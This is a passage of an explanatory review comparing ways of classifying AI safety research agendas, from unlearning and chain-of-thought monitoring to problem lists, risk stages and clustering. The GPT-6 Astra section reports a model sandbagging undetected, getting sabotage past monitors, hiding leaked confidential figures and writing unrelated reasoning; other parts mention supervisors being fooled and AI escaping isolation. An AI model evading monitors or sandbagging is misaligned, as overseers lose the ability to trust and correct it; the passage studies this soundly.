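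ARIA's experience also suggests that work on social problems shouldn't be left until the technical ones are solved. The programme still lacks much of the mathematics for a gatekeeper that could handle powerful AI in the open world. But Ammann changed its direction partly because governments and companies seemed unlikely to agree to use one in time.

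## Work that fits more than one family

An agenda's family can depend on what its researchers study or change, what access to a model they need, or what they would achieve if they succeeded. These criteria often give the same answer. For example, someone looking for circuits studies a network's internals, needs access to them, and would succeed by understanding them. For the six agendas below, the criteria give different answers. Sorting by access gives only two groups, black-box and white-box, which are headings in the 2025 review but not among the seven families.

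| Agenda | What it studies or changes | Access needed | What success would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | A trained model: control | Mostly white-box | The same result as filtering: data |
| Activation engineering | A running model: control | White-box | Control or understanding |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A model's reasoning: understanding | Black-box | Control or scalable oversight |
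| Data attribution | The effects of training examples: data | White-box, plus the training data | Understanding |
| Debate | A way to supervise, or an idealised game: scalable oversight or theory | Black-box, or no model at all | Scalable oversight |
| Evaluations | Behaviour: understanding | Mostly black-box | Understanding, or control if a bad result stops a release |

### Unlearning

Unlearning counts as control work because it usually changes a finished model. In 2024 the reviewers mentioned it in a pointer below activation engineering, which is in the control family. The 2025 list includes both mostly black-box and mostly white-box unlearning methods, so grouping by access would split the agenda. The mostly black-box methods usually change the weights too, so "black-box" here can only mean that the researchers don't need to know what the weights represent.

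Grouping methods by their results puts unlearning beside data filtering. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls both "capability limitation", along with distillation, which trains one model on another's output. *Position* (2026) argues that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, because alignment depends on context and people's preferences, while capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them. It divides capability control into changes to the training data, changes to the model's weights or representations, and guardrails around the finished system, so filtering and unlearning fall into different groups even though they share a goal.

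Sorting by results is difficult partly because nobody knows the result in advance. *Critique of machine unlearning*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. Circuit breaking looked like removal, but the knowledge came back when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on encyclopedia articles, so its result places the method closer to a safeguard.

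*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that unlearning is more limited as a way to control capabilities than as a way to remove particular data. One likely reason is that a model can sometimes rebuild a capability from harmless information it retains, but can't easily reconstruct a deleted phone number.

Here it is better to sort work by what the researchers change, because that is known from the start. Most unlearning work then belongs in the control family. The four works in the 2025 list that intervene before or during pretraining would move out, as they have more in common with data filtering.

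### Activation engineering

*Open problems in activation engineering* recommends the method for both steering and understanding models. In a common version, researchers record a layer's activations, *h*, on two contrasting sets of prompts, for example honest and dishonest ones. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *v*, and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

*v* = average *h* (honest prompts) − average *h* (dishonest prompts)

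new *h* = *h* + α*v*

α sets the strength of the push. If the model becomes more honest, the researchers have improved its behaviour and also found evidence that *v* is related to honesty, so the same experiment can count as both control and understanding.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* puts the agenda under control but calls it "as much an intervention-based approach to interpretability". Even people who only want to steer models disagree about how much the method must achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors*, one participant hopes for gains on top of prompting and fine-tuning. Another says the vectors need to work only up to roughly human-level automated safety research.

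Activation engineering requires access to a model's activations, so classifying by access makes it white-box work, which is how the 2025 reviewers listed it. But they put inference-time steering under black-box safety, although it too can change a model's activations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* describes that agenda as working "without touching weights", but one of its four outputs is called *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. The entry's theory of change is the same list of assumptions that the reviewers give for iterative alignment, so they may have grouped the two by how they are hoped to improve safety rather than by their methods.

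### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a monitor as an automated system that reads these steps and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one, or examine it more closely.

Chain-of-thought monitoring counts as black-box work because the monitor needs only text. Arb Research describes the reasoning as output and contrasts it with a model's "actual internal states". OpenAI, however, calls it an "internal chain of thought", and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) presents monitoring as a way to stop treating advanced AI as an impenetrable black box. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model outputs the reasoning as text and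 people read it to learn how the model reached its decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares the reasoning to the activations at a single layer, which also show only part of the process.

The agenda's history is mixed too. Stanford AI Lab traces it to the monitoring of complex systems for rare failures and to earlier research on models that explain their answers. Naihin and colleagues combined the two in 2023 by monitoring an AI agent's written "thoughts" and actions, and found that reading the thoughts helped catch unsafe code. The phrase "CoT monitoring" appeared only in 2025, and about 30 papers used it within a year. Under "control", the 2024 Shallow review already listed a one-person agenda on keeping written reasoning informative. It also listed Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight" among the agendas with no public output that year.

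Some work also fits more than one family when agendas are grouped by what success would achieve. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part argument that a model is safe to use. Developers would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning. They would then show that a monitor can detect any dangerous capabilities that the reasoning adds. Schulz thinks monitoring could help show either that a model's safeguards would contain it or that the model is trustworthy.

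#### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested this by having a second model answer a question about what Astra had done during a task, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answer, or all three.

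Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions, but they did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra tended to write less reasoning, and sometimes almost none, so the monitors lacked evidence they needed. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

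Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The researchers gave it instructions such as to alternate capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran from 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told not to think about a history question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly. Written reasoning is poor evidence of how a model reached an answer if the model can write about something else and still get the answer right.

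When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. There was no evidence that it could hide reasoning it needed to complete a task. In one sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that saw everything caught nearly all the attempts, while monitors that saw only the reasoning did much worse. OpenAI was testing its own product, and most of the worrying results come from cases where it asked Astra to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

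Future designs could make monitoring harder still. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the 2024 review named under its agenda on written reasoning, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

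There is still a case for a separate heading, but it is narrower than before because monitoring is becoming part of a broader agenda. OpenAI got better results with monitors that see actions as well as the chain of thought, and it concludes that auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought are important. It is also considering activation monitoring and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. All of this could fit under AI control.

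How to keep written reasoning informative is still a distinct question, and no other agenda in the 2025 list has it as its main subject. Researchers need to know which kinds of training and design make the reasoning less informative, and how to measure the loss. The heading would lose its purpose if models stopped reasoning in readable text, and supporters of the approach warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it might not scale to superintelligence.

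### Data attribution

In data attribution, the most direct way to measure what particular training examples contributed is to train the model twice:

influence = behaviour with the examples − behaviour without them

For example, if a model flattered users in 30% of its answers when trained with a set of documents and in 24% when trained without them, the documents' influence would be 6 percentage points. Retraining a large model for every document would cost too much, so researchers usually estimate the influence from the trained model's weights.

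Tracing a model's behaviour to its source in the training data belongs in the understanding family, because the immediate result is an explanation. It doesn't pass the test for the data family because tracing alone doesn't make the model safer. Someone still has to remove the source and train again. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the 12 papers on this work under white-box safety.

The terms black-box and white-box don't show whether an agenda needs access to the training data. Anyone can download an open model and study its circuits, but they can't trace its behaviour to training documents that the developer keeps private. Data filtering also requires the training data, yet the reviewers put it under black-box safety. Grouping agendas by whether they need the training data would put tracing and filtering together, which would help someone deciding what companies should share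 with outside researchers.

### Debate

Some researchers run debates between AIs, while others prove theorems about idealised debaters. The proofs use complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve or check a problem grows with the problem's size.

Suppose a debater presents an argument with 1,048,576 steps, one of which is wrong. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has only one step to check, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. An argument twice as long needs only one more round. This assumes that the critic can always tell which half is wrong. Theorists want to know when an honest debater can do this and how much computation it needs.

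Theorists who study debate treat it as an abstract game and prove results about it, so their work counts as theory. The 2025 list names the UK's AI Security Institute under both debate, which is in the "make AI solve it" family, and "asymptotic guarantees", which is in the theory family. Researchers on the second agenda try to prove that a safety process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data and training time.

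It makes most sense to sort debate by what its success would achieve. Both the experiments and the proofs are meant to help a judge supervise a more capable system, and a correct proof that could never help with this would still have failed at its purpose. A reader looking for complexity theory would need a cross-reference to debate.

### Evaluations

In 2024 the reviewers put evaluations in the "understanding" category but described them as "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". Other entries named the alignment problems that success would help with, but the entry for evaluations said "none; a barometer for risk". Evaluations got their own family a year later. Its page, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals*, lists 12 agendas with 183 papers, counting repeats.

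This family groups together people who produce tests, but most of the tests could instead go with the work they serve. For instance, tests of hidden messages in written reasoning are relevant to chain-of-thought monitoring, and tests of knowledge about biological weapons show whether unlearning has worked. Readers of the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, also disagreed about this, and one wanted to move control evaluations into a category for AI control, alongside the methods they assess.

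Measuring a danger doesn't reduce it, as the 2024 description says, but people can make a decision depend on the measurement. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra, the model had to go through alignment evaluations that could block its use. An evaluation used this way is part of a control system, even if the same test would count only as understanding in an academic paper. So what a successful evaluation achieves depends on who uses it, which a reviewer sorting papers may not know. It is easier to tell what the researchers study, and on that basis evaluations belong under understanding, even though the size of the area earned them a separate heading.

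### Measuring agreement between classifiers

If reasonable people can answer these questions differently, it would help to know how often they do. One way to find out is to have two people sort the same agendas separately and compare the results. The percentage on which they agree is misleading by itself, because they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

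A kappa of 1 means that they agreed on everything, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

Here is an invented example. Two reviewers each sort 100 agendas into the seven families. Both put 30 in the first family, 25 in the second, 15 in the third, 10 in each of the next two and 5 in each of the last two, though not always the same agendas. If each had assigned agendas at random in those proportions, both would choose the first family for a given agenda with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Adding the same calculation for every family gives a chance agreement of

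0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.20

Suppose the reviewers agree on 70 of the 100 agendas. Then

κ = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625

The two reviewers achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance. If there were only two families and both reviewers put 80 of the 100 agendas in the larger one, chance agreement would be 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06.

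No one appears to have published a kappa, or a similar measure of agreement, for how people sort AI safety agendas into families. The 2025 review nearly produced the data needed, because both a language model and people classified its links. But if the people could see the model's proposals, the two sets of answers were not independent.

A useful study would ask two people to sort a sample of agendas using only the names of the families, and another two to sort the same sample using one stated question, such as what the researchers change. If kappa were much higher for the second pair, much of the first pair's disagreement would probably come from answering different questions. If kappa were low for both pairs, the descriptions of the work might be too vague to sort by. A high kappa wouldn't show that the grouping was good, since two people who sorted agendas by the first letter of each agenda's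 name would also agree perfectly.

### One place or several

The main argument for putting each agenda in only one family is that readers can find it more easily under a single, predictable heading. The 2024 reviewers wanted people to be able to find "that thing you vaguely remember reading about". Counting each agenda once also means the families' totals add up to the number of agendas. Having to choose a family makes reviewers decide what each heading means. If they can always list an agenda twice, they may never notice that two headings overlap.

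The argument for listing an agenda under several families is that a single listing hides real connections. Someone looking for ways to control models in the 2025 list could easily miss activation engineering and pragmatic interpretability, because both are listed as white-box agendas. Yet Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the aim of pragmatic interpretability as the rapid development of "monitoring and control tools". Multiple listings also make a list more stable. If activation engineering had been listed under both understanding and control in 2024, it would not have seemed to move when the reviewers' main question changed.

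Listing an agenda under every family it fits soon makes the headings less useful, because readers see the same entries repeatedly and learn little about how the families differ. Chain-of-thought monitoring could reasonably go in three of the seven families, and so could unlearning if its pretraining methods count.

A good compromise is to assign each agenda to one main family using a stated question, and to record the answers to the other questions as labels. The 2025 website already has a sortable table with columns for the target case, the approach and the problems addressed, but it has none for what researchers change or what access they need. With those two columns, a reader could group data filtering with data attribution without the reviewers moving either one.

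## Groupings by problem, risk and stage of development

The seven families mostly sort research by method. Other reviewers have sorted much the same research by the problem it addresses, the property it would give an AI, the harm it would prevent, or the stage of development at which it would be useful. Two agendas that belong to the same group under one of these schemes can fall into unrelated groups under another.

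### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by an AI's poor design. It groups the problems by cause. Its running example is a household cleaning robot (recounted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024).

| Where the trouble starts | Problem | What a cleaning robot might do |
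|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Avoiding side effects | Break a vase that stands in its way |
| The objective is wrong | Avoiding reward hacking | Hide dirt, because it earns a reward for seeing none |
| Checking the objective costs too much to do often | Scalable supervision | Clean badly in rooms its owner rarely inspects |
| The learning process | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while looking for a quicker way to clean |
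| The learning process | Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor |

A list like this lets people try very different methods on the same problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned four of the five problems into small simulated worlds for testing agents that learn from rewards. The two learning algorithms tested became good at earning the reward they were given, but failed where it differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to handle the difference.

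The problems have stayed more relevant than the experiments. Four of them still have a place in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, although side effects has no entry of its own. In 2016 the difficulty with supervision was the time and expense of checking an AI's work often enough. Researchers in scalable oversight now also worry that people couldn't judge the work even if they had plenty of time.

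The 2016 list is about accidents, so it leaves out deliberate misuse. It also barely covers what happens once a whole society depends on AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* contrasts it with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, who widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

### Dalrymple's thirteen problems

David Dalrymple wrote a later list of safety problems for much more capable AI, which he first posted as a tweet. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) also explains how his own plan, now called Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* labels each agenda with the problems on this list that its reviewers guess the agenda would help with if it succeeded, and gives the number of agendas for each problem in 2025.

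| | Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| 2 | Corrigibility does not come naturally to an agent with a goal | 6 |
| 3 | Pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| 4 | Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| 5 | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources | 8 |
| 6 | Pivotal processes probably need plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |
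| 7 | A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| 8 | A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| 9 | People can't be full parties to a bargain between superintelligences over values | 3 |
| 10 | Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| 11 | Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| 12 | An AI kept in isolation may find a way out | 8 |
| 13 | Pivotal processes should be fair to everyone | 4 |

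A pivotal process is an action drastic enough to prevent a catastrophe from AI.

Of the 128 labels, 79 (62%) are for problems 1, 4 and 7. A list sorted by method could not show this concentration, or that problem 6 has no labels. That zero is misleading, because *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* set problem 6 aside as largely outside its scope. It also warned that problems 3, 11 and 13 would appear only rarely, with large error bars. Dalrymple's own answers to problems 3 and 11 are mostly political. He wants international agreement on what a pivotal process should aim for, and worldwide limits on computing power. The Shallow review leaves out policy, so its low counts don't show that few people are working on these problems.

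The list also comes from one view of the danger, in which a superintelligence arrives and somebody has to contain it or use it to prevent a catastrophe. The reviewers acknowledge this by calling the problems both "orthodox" and "noncanonical" on the same page. People who do iterative alignment, the routine tuning of models on feedback, mostly don't share that view. In 2024 the reviewers gave this agenda no number from the list, wrote that it "implicitly questions this framing", and estimated that the equivalent of more than 1,000 people worked on it full-time. A grouping based on Dalrymple's problems would therefore leave out the largest agenda in the review.

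Researchers don't always accept their labels. The leader of a small theory group objected to number 9, saying he hoped to clarify most of these problems rather than solve them, so that others could solve, postpone or avoid them. The reviewers replaced the number with his explanation. Another commenter, who works on collective intelligence, said his research was aimed directly at problems 11 and 13. When asked whether that was true of the whole agenda, he replied that the description "cuts off some nuance", because it covered only the part of the work that can be framed as avoiding very bad outcomes.

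### How much two agendas overlap

With labels like these, it is possible to calculate how much two agendas have in common. Jaccard overlap is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In 2024 the reviewers linked mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks, to problems 1, 7 and 12. They linked guaranteed-safe AI to problems 1, 4, 7, 9 and 12, and developmental interpretability, which studies the moments in training when new structures form inside a network, only to problem 4.

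| Pair | Shared problems | All problems | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability and guaranteed-safe AI | 1, 7, 12 | 1, 4, 7, 9, 12 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI and developmental interpretability | 4 | 1, 4, 7, 9, 12 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Mechanistic and developmental interpretability | None | 1, 4, 7, 12 | 0/4 = 0 |

The two kinds of interpretability have no overlap in the problems they address, although both study the insides of trained networks and the reviewers put both under "understand existing models". Mechanistic interpretability overlaps much more with a plan to prove that an AI's actions are safe. In the same edition, sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's work on debate are both listed under problems 1 and 7, so their overlap is complete (a score of 1). Someone looking for a backup in case sparse autoencoders disappoint might miss debate if they looked only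 within the same family.

Each set is so small that one label can change these scores considerably. The reviewers hoped that mechanistic interpretability would help "root out e.g. deception", and that developmental interpretability would catch deceptiveness early in training. Both hopes seem relevant to problem 7, but only mechanistic interpretability has that label. Adding the label to developmental interpretability would raise the pair's overlap from 0 to 0.25.

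The score of 0.6 could easily be lower. Dalrymple's plan, which is part of guaranteed-safe AI, offers an answer to all thirteen problems. If the reviewers had accepted his claims, guaranteed-safe AI would have thirteen labels and its overlap with mechanistic interpretability would be 3/13, or about 0.23. Two changes that a reasonable reviewer might make would therefore reverse the order of the pairs.

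Jaccard overlap also gives every problem the same weight. In 2025, 26 agendas had problem 7 and only eight had problem 12, so sharing problem 12 is more unusual.

### Properties and challenges

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Jiaming Ji and colleagues, 2023) starts from four properties a good AI would have: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It then divides the research into forward alignment, which trains an AI to be aligned, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether it is aligned and governs its use.

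This grouping suits someone who has to write requirements for an AI, because it connects each property they might ask for with ways to build and check it. It works less well for research that is only a means to something else. Many people study a network's internals to find out whether it is lying, and don't much care about interpretability for its own sake. A list of properties for a single AI can also miss harm that several AIs cause together.

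*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Usman Anwar and colleagues, 2024) starts from what people don't yet know or can't yet do. It describes 18 challenges in three groups: scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical challenges. The sociotechnical group covers the question of whose values a model should have, along with misuse, trustworthiness, economic disruption and gaps in governance.

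The Shallow review excludes misuse and governance, which belong to the sociotechnical family. Anwar and colleagues put the safety of groups of AIs under scientific understanding, whereas Arb Research made it the centre of "multi-agent first". Both choices make sense, because researchers don't yet understand very well how groups of AI agents behave, and the whole group has to be safe.

A list of challenges helps a new researcher find an open question. It is less useful for finding who is already working on one or which methods look promising. It can also become outdated quickly, since challenges no longer belong on it once they are solved.

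### Stages of risk management

Companies and governments have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and what to do if it causes harm afterwards. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in 2025, which arranges research around such decisions in three areas:

- Risk assessment is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
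- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- Control means monitoring a system after its creation and stepping in when necessary.

"Control" here is much closer to AI control than to the control family, because training a model to behave well counts as development.

The contributors illustrate how the areas overlap with a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If "the system" means the language model alone, the filter monitors it from outside and so belongs to control. If the system includes the filter, building the filter is part of development. (The caption to their diagram gives different area numbers for these two cases, apparently by mistake.) A company could therefore move work from one area to the other just by changing what it counts as part of its product.

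The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has four areas. In 2025, "societal resilience research" was the last part of the control area. The contributors made it a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem from control to the new area, and added research on responding to incidents and on infrastructure for AI agents. The control area still covers monitoring particular systems and how to control very capable ones.

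This change would have been hard to make in a grouping by method, since screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software quickly share almost no techniques. They belong together because both reduce the damage when somebody misuses an AI that developers failed to make safe.

Theoretical work doesn't clearly belong to any one stage. A precise definition of "agent" might help people specify, build or test an AI, or it might not help with any of these for years. The development stage is also so broad that it includes most work on data and a large part of the control family. The stages don't always come in order, either. According to the 2026 contributors, companies now use AI to oversee other AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Developers need to control such an AI while they are still deciding whether to release anything.

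### Kinds of harm

The 2026 edition also sorts its priorities a second time, for policymakers, into seven areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control, including oversight of AI that helps to develop AI

Each priority has a reference to the main report section that covers it, so readers can see where one method serves several purposes. For example, filters for training data appear under biology, child safety and open-weight models.

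The second list also shows that data filtering can need different kinds of work for different risks. For child safety, the contributors consider the science fairly mature, and the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. In biology, they still want studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and tests of whether someone can retrain a model to recover knowledge that its developers removed. A grouping by method would put both sets of filters under data, and might suggest that both need better research.

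Two of the seven areas, open-weight models and agents, are a kind of product and a way of using AI rather than harms. They can therefore overlap with the other areas. For example, a downloaded model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both biology and open-weight models. The contributors list open-weight models separately because they estimate that these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and because a company can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

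The list includes less research with more general benefits. None of the seven sets of priorities mentions interpretability by name, even though it could help with several of them. The contributors add a short list of work that applies to every area, such as agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reporting, but these are mostly rules and infrastructure. A government that funded research strictly according to the harms it addresses might easily neglect basic science.

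### Research areas

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* has eight main headings:

- alignment
- security
- robustness and reliability
- interpretability and transparency
- formal methods and structured reasoning
- evaluation and deployment
- model governance
- socio-technical factors

The taxonomy's author says that its categories follow research areas rather than threat models or stages in a model's life, but he doesn't give a reason. He may have wanted headings that academics would recognise, since he describes the taxonomy as somewhat biased towards academia. A reader copied it into a spreadsheet and added columns for each topic's main papers, laboratories and conferences. Those columns would be much harder to fill in for a topic like "a superintelligence can fool human supervisors".

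Some of the categories still reflect the rejected principles. Security is largely about a threat, namely somebody attacking the model or trying to steal it. "Evaluation and deployment" and a subheading on fine-tuning both name stages. It may be impossible to avoid these principles, because some academic fields formed around a threat or a stage.

These headings include established fields that reviews of agendas tend to leave out, such as privacy, watermarking and measuring a model's uncertainty. They also split up newer agendas. AI control, for example, has no heading, and its techniques are divided between runtime monitoring and containment. The table shows where some other work falls in this taxonomy and in the 2026 Singapore report. Where the taxonomy doesn't name the work, the table gives the closest heading.

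| Work | Research area | Stage | Harm or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Model governance | Development | Biology; child safety; open-weight models |
| Removing capabilities from a trained model | Interpretability and transparency | Development | Biology; child safety; open-weight models |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Evaluation and deployment | Control | Loss of control |
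| Stopping hidden instructions from hijacking an agent | Security | Development | AI agents |
| Screening DNA orders | None | Societal resilience | Biology |

Filtering and capability removal belong to distant research areas but have the same entries in the last two columns. A student choosing what to learn would need to know that they require different skills, while an official who wants to keep knowledge of weapons out of public models can treat them as alternatives.

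### Approach and difficulty

In *Defining alignment research*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed sorting research on a grid. Its rows are engineering, which tries to make things work; behaviourist science, which studies what a model does; and cognitivist science, which studies the thinking behind it. The columns run from a model's average behaviour to its worst, with a "pessimistic" case in between.

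To separate alignment research from research that makes AI more capable, Ngo sorts research by how people work and which failures they focus on. The closer research is to the worst-case, cognitivist corner, where he puts agent foundations, the more he counts it as alignment. Scaling, or making models larger, is in the opposite corner. He argues that sorting by effects doesn't work. Training on human feedback makes a model more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks, and methods for catching an AI's mistakes can also produce better training data. Even when researchers can foresee an effect, they often disagree about whether it is good.

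The Shallow reviewers borrowed Ngo's grid but changed what the columns mean. Ngo's columns describe how rare and how bad a model's failures are, while the "target case" in the 2024 edition describes how hard alignment turns out to be. An agenda is optimistic if it would help in a world where, for instance, models write down their reasoning faithfully and struggle to deceive people at the first attempt. It is worst-case if it is meant for a world full of AIs that seek power and hide it. The reviewers also added a row for mathematics and philosophy.

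| Agenda | Ngo | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on human feedback | Engineering, pessimistic | Engineering, optimistic |
| Concept-based interpretability | Cognitivist, average | Cognitive, optimistic or pessimistic |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Cognitivist, pessimistic | Cognitive, pessimistic |
| AI control | Behaviourist, worst-case | Engineering and behavioural, worst-case |

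Someone trying to prevent a very rare failure in a model that is otherwise easy to align is doing worst-case research in Ngo's sense, but the reviewers could classify the same work as optimistic. The 2025 entries make confusion more likely because some use Ngo's original term, "average case", while *Methodology* still describes the label as a measure of optimism.

The grid classes both mechanistic and developmental interpretability as cognitive and pessimistic, a similarity the problem labels don't show because the two have no problems in common. It also shows whether a field is preparing only for the easier possibilities. But it doesn't show subject matter, and many unrelated agendas share a square. Ngo calls the exact placement of each field "inherently subjective".

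A commenter on his post also pointed out that "average" is unclear without saying which situations are being averaged over. The commenter preferred to distinguish fragile methods from robust ones. A fragile method is good enough if people can repair the system after each failure, but a robust one is necessary when they can't tolerate even one failure.

### Whether any axis is more fundamental

There is a good case for grouping agendas by method first, because people can check which method a paper uses. A reviewer can tell from a paper whether an experiment involved training a sparse autoencoder. The reviewer can only guess whether the work will ever stop an AI from deceiving anyone, and Ngo's argument suggests that such guesses will often be bad. For example, physicists who studied the motion of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth. People who disagree about the dangers of AI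 can still agree on what an experiment involved, but they couldn't agree on Dalrymple's list, since many of them doubt that superintelligence is the danger to worry about.

The case for grouping by problem is that methods such as sparse autoencoders matter only for the problems they help solve. A list of methods covers only what people are already doing, so readers can't use it to find what has been overlooked. Researchers could be busy in all seven families while a serious danger went unstudied. The Singapore contributors gave resilience its own area after looking at harm that was already happening, and a survey of popular techniques would probably not have led them there. Problems also last longer than methods. People still worry about reward hacking ten years after the cleaning robot example, though they now study it in language models.

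Problem seems more fundamental as a reason for doing research, but it is a poor guide to how well protected anyone is. Suppose three agendas address the same problem and each has a 20% chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. If all three depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and all would work if it were, the probability is only 20%. The problem labels would be the same in both cases.

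Sorting agendas by method helps a little, since those that use the same technique may fail for the same reason. But different techniques can also depend on the same assumptions. Arb Research lists the same chain of assumptions for three different techniques: iterative alignment, inoculation prompting and inference-time steering. If those assumptions are false, all three could fail.

None of these groupings sorts agendas mainly by their assumptions. The reviewers' target case comes closest, because it records how favourable the world would have to be for an agenda to help. But it has only three levels, so it can't distinguish agendas that rest on different but equally optimistic assumptions. The entries on theory of change often name the assumptions, so a reader could sort agendas by them, but would have to read every entry.

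## Groupings made by computer

In the groupings described so far, people chose the headings and sorted research under them. A program can instead start from the papers and look for groups among them. This is more objective in one way, because nobody decides in advance where each paper belongs. But people still make choices at every step, and different choices can produce different groups.

### From texts to clusters

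The usual method has five steps.

1. Researchers collect texts, often only titles and abstracts.
2. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Texts on similar subjects should get similar vectors.
3. Another program shortens the vectors. A common one, UMAP, tries to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours, as *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) explains.
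4. A clustering algorithm puts nearby texts into groups.
5. A person or a language model names each group.

In k-means clustering, researchers choose the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm then looks for *k* centres that minimise

total = sum over all texts of (distance to the nearest centre)²

Suppose four papers lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. With one cluster, the centre is at 3 and the squared distances from it total 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26. Two clusters, centred at 0.5 and 5.5, reduce the total to 1. Three clusters reduce it to 0.5, and four to zero. More clusters nearly always give a lower total, so researchers look for the "elbow", the point after which extra clusters help little. In this example the elbow is clearly at two clusters. With real papers the total may level off gradually, and two people could reasonably choose different numbers of clusters.

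The silhouette score is another way to choose. For each paper, *a* is the average distance to the other papers in its cluster, and *b* is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With two clusters, the paper at 0 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5.5, so it scores 0.82. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) describes a system that writes literature surveys. The system picks the number of clusters with the highest average score, but it considers only 5 to 15 clusters, so it could never divide a field with thirty distinct subfields into thirty clusters.

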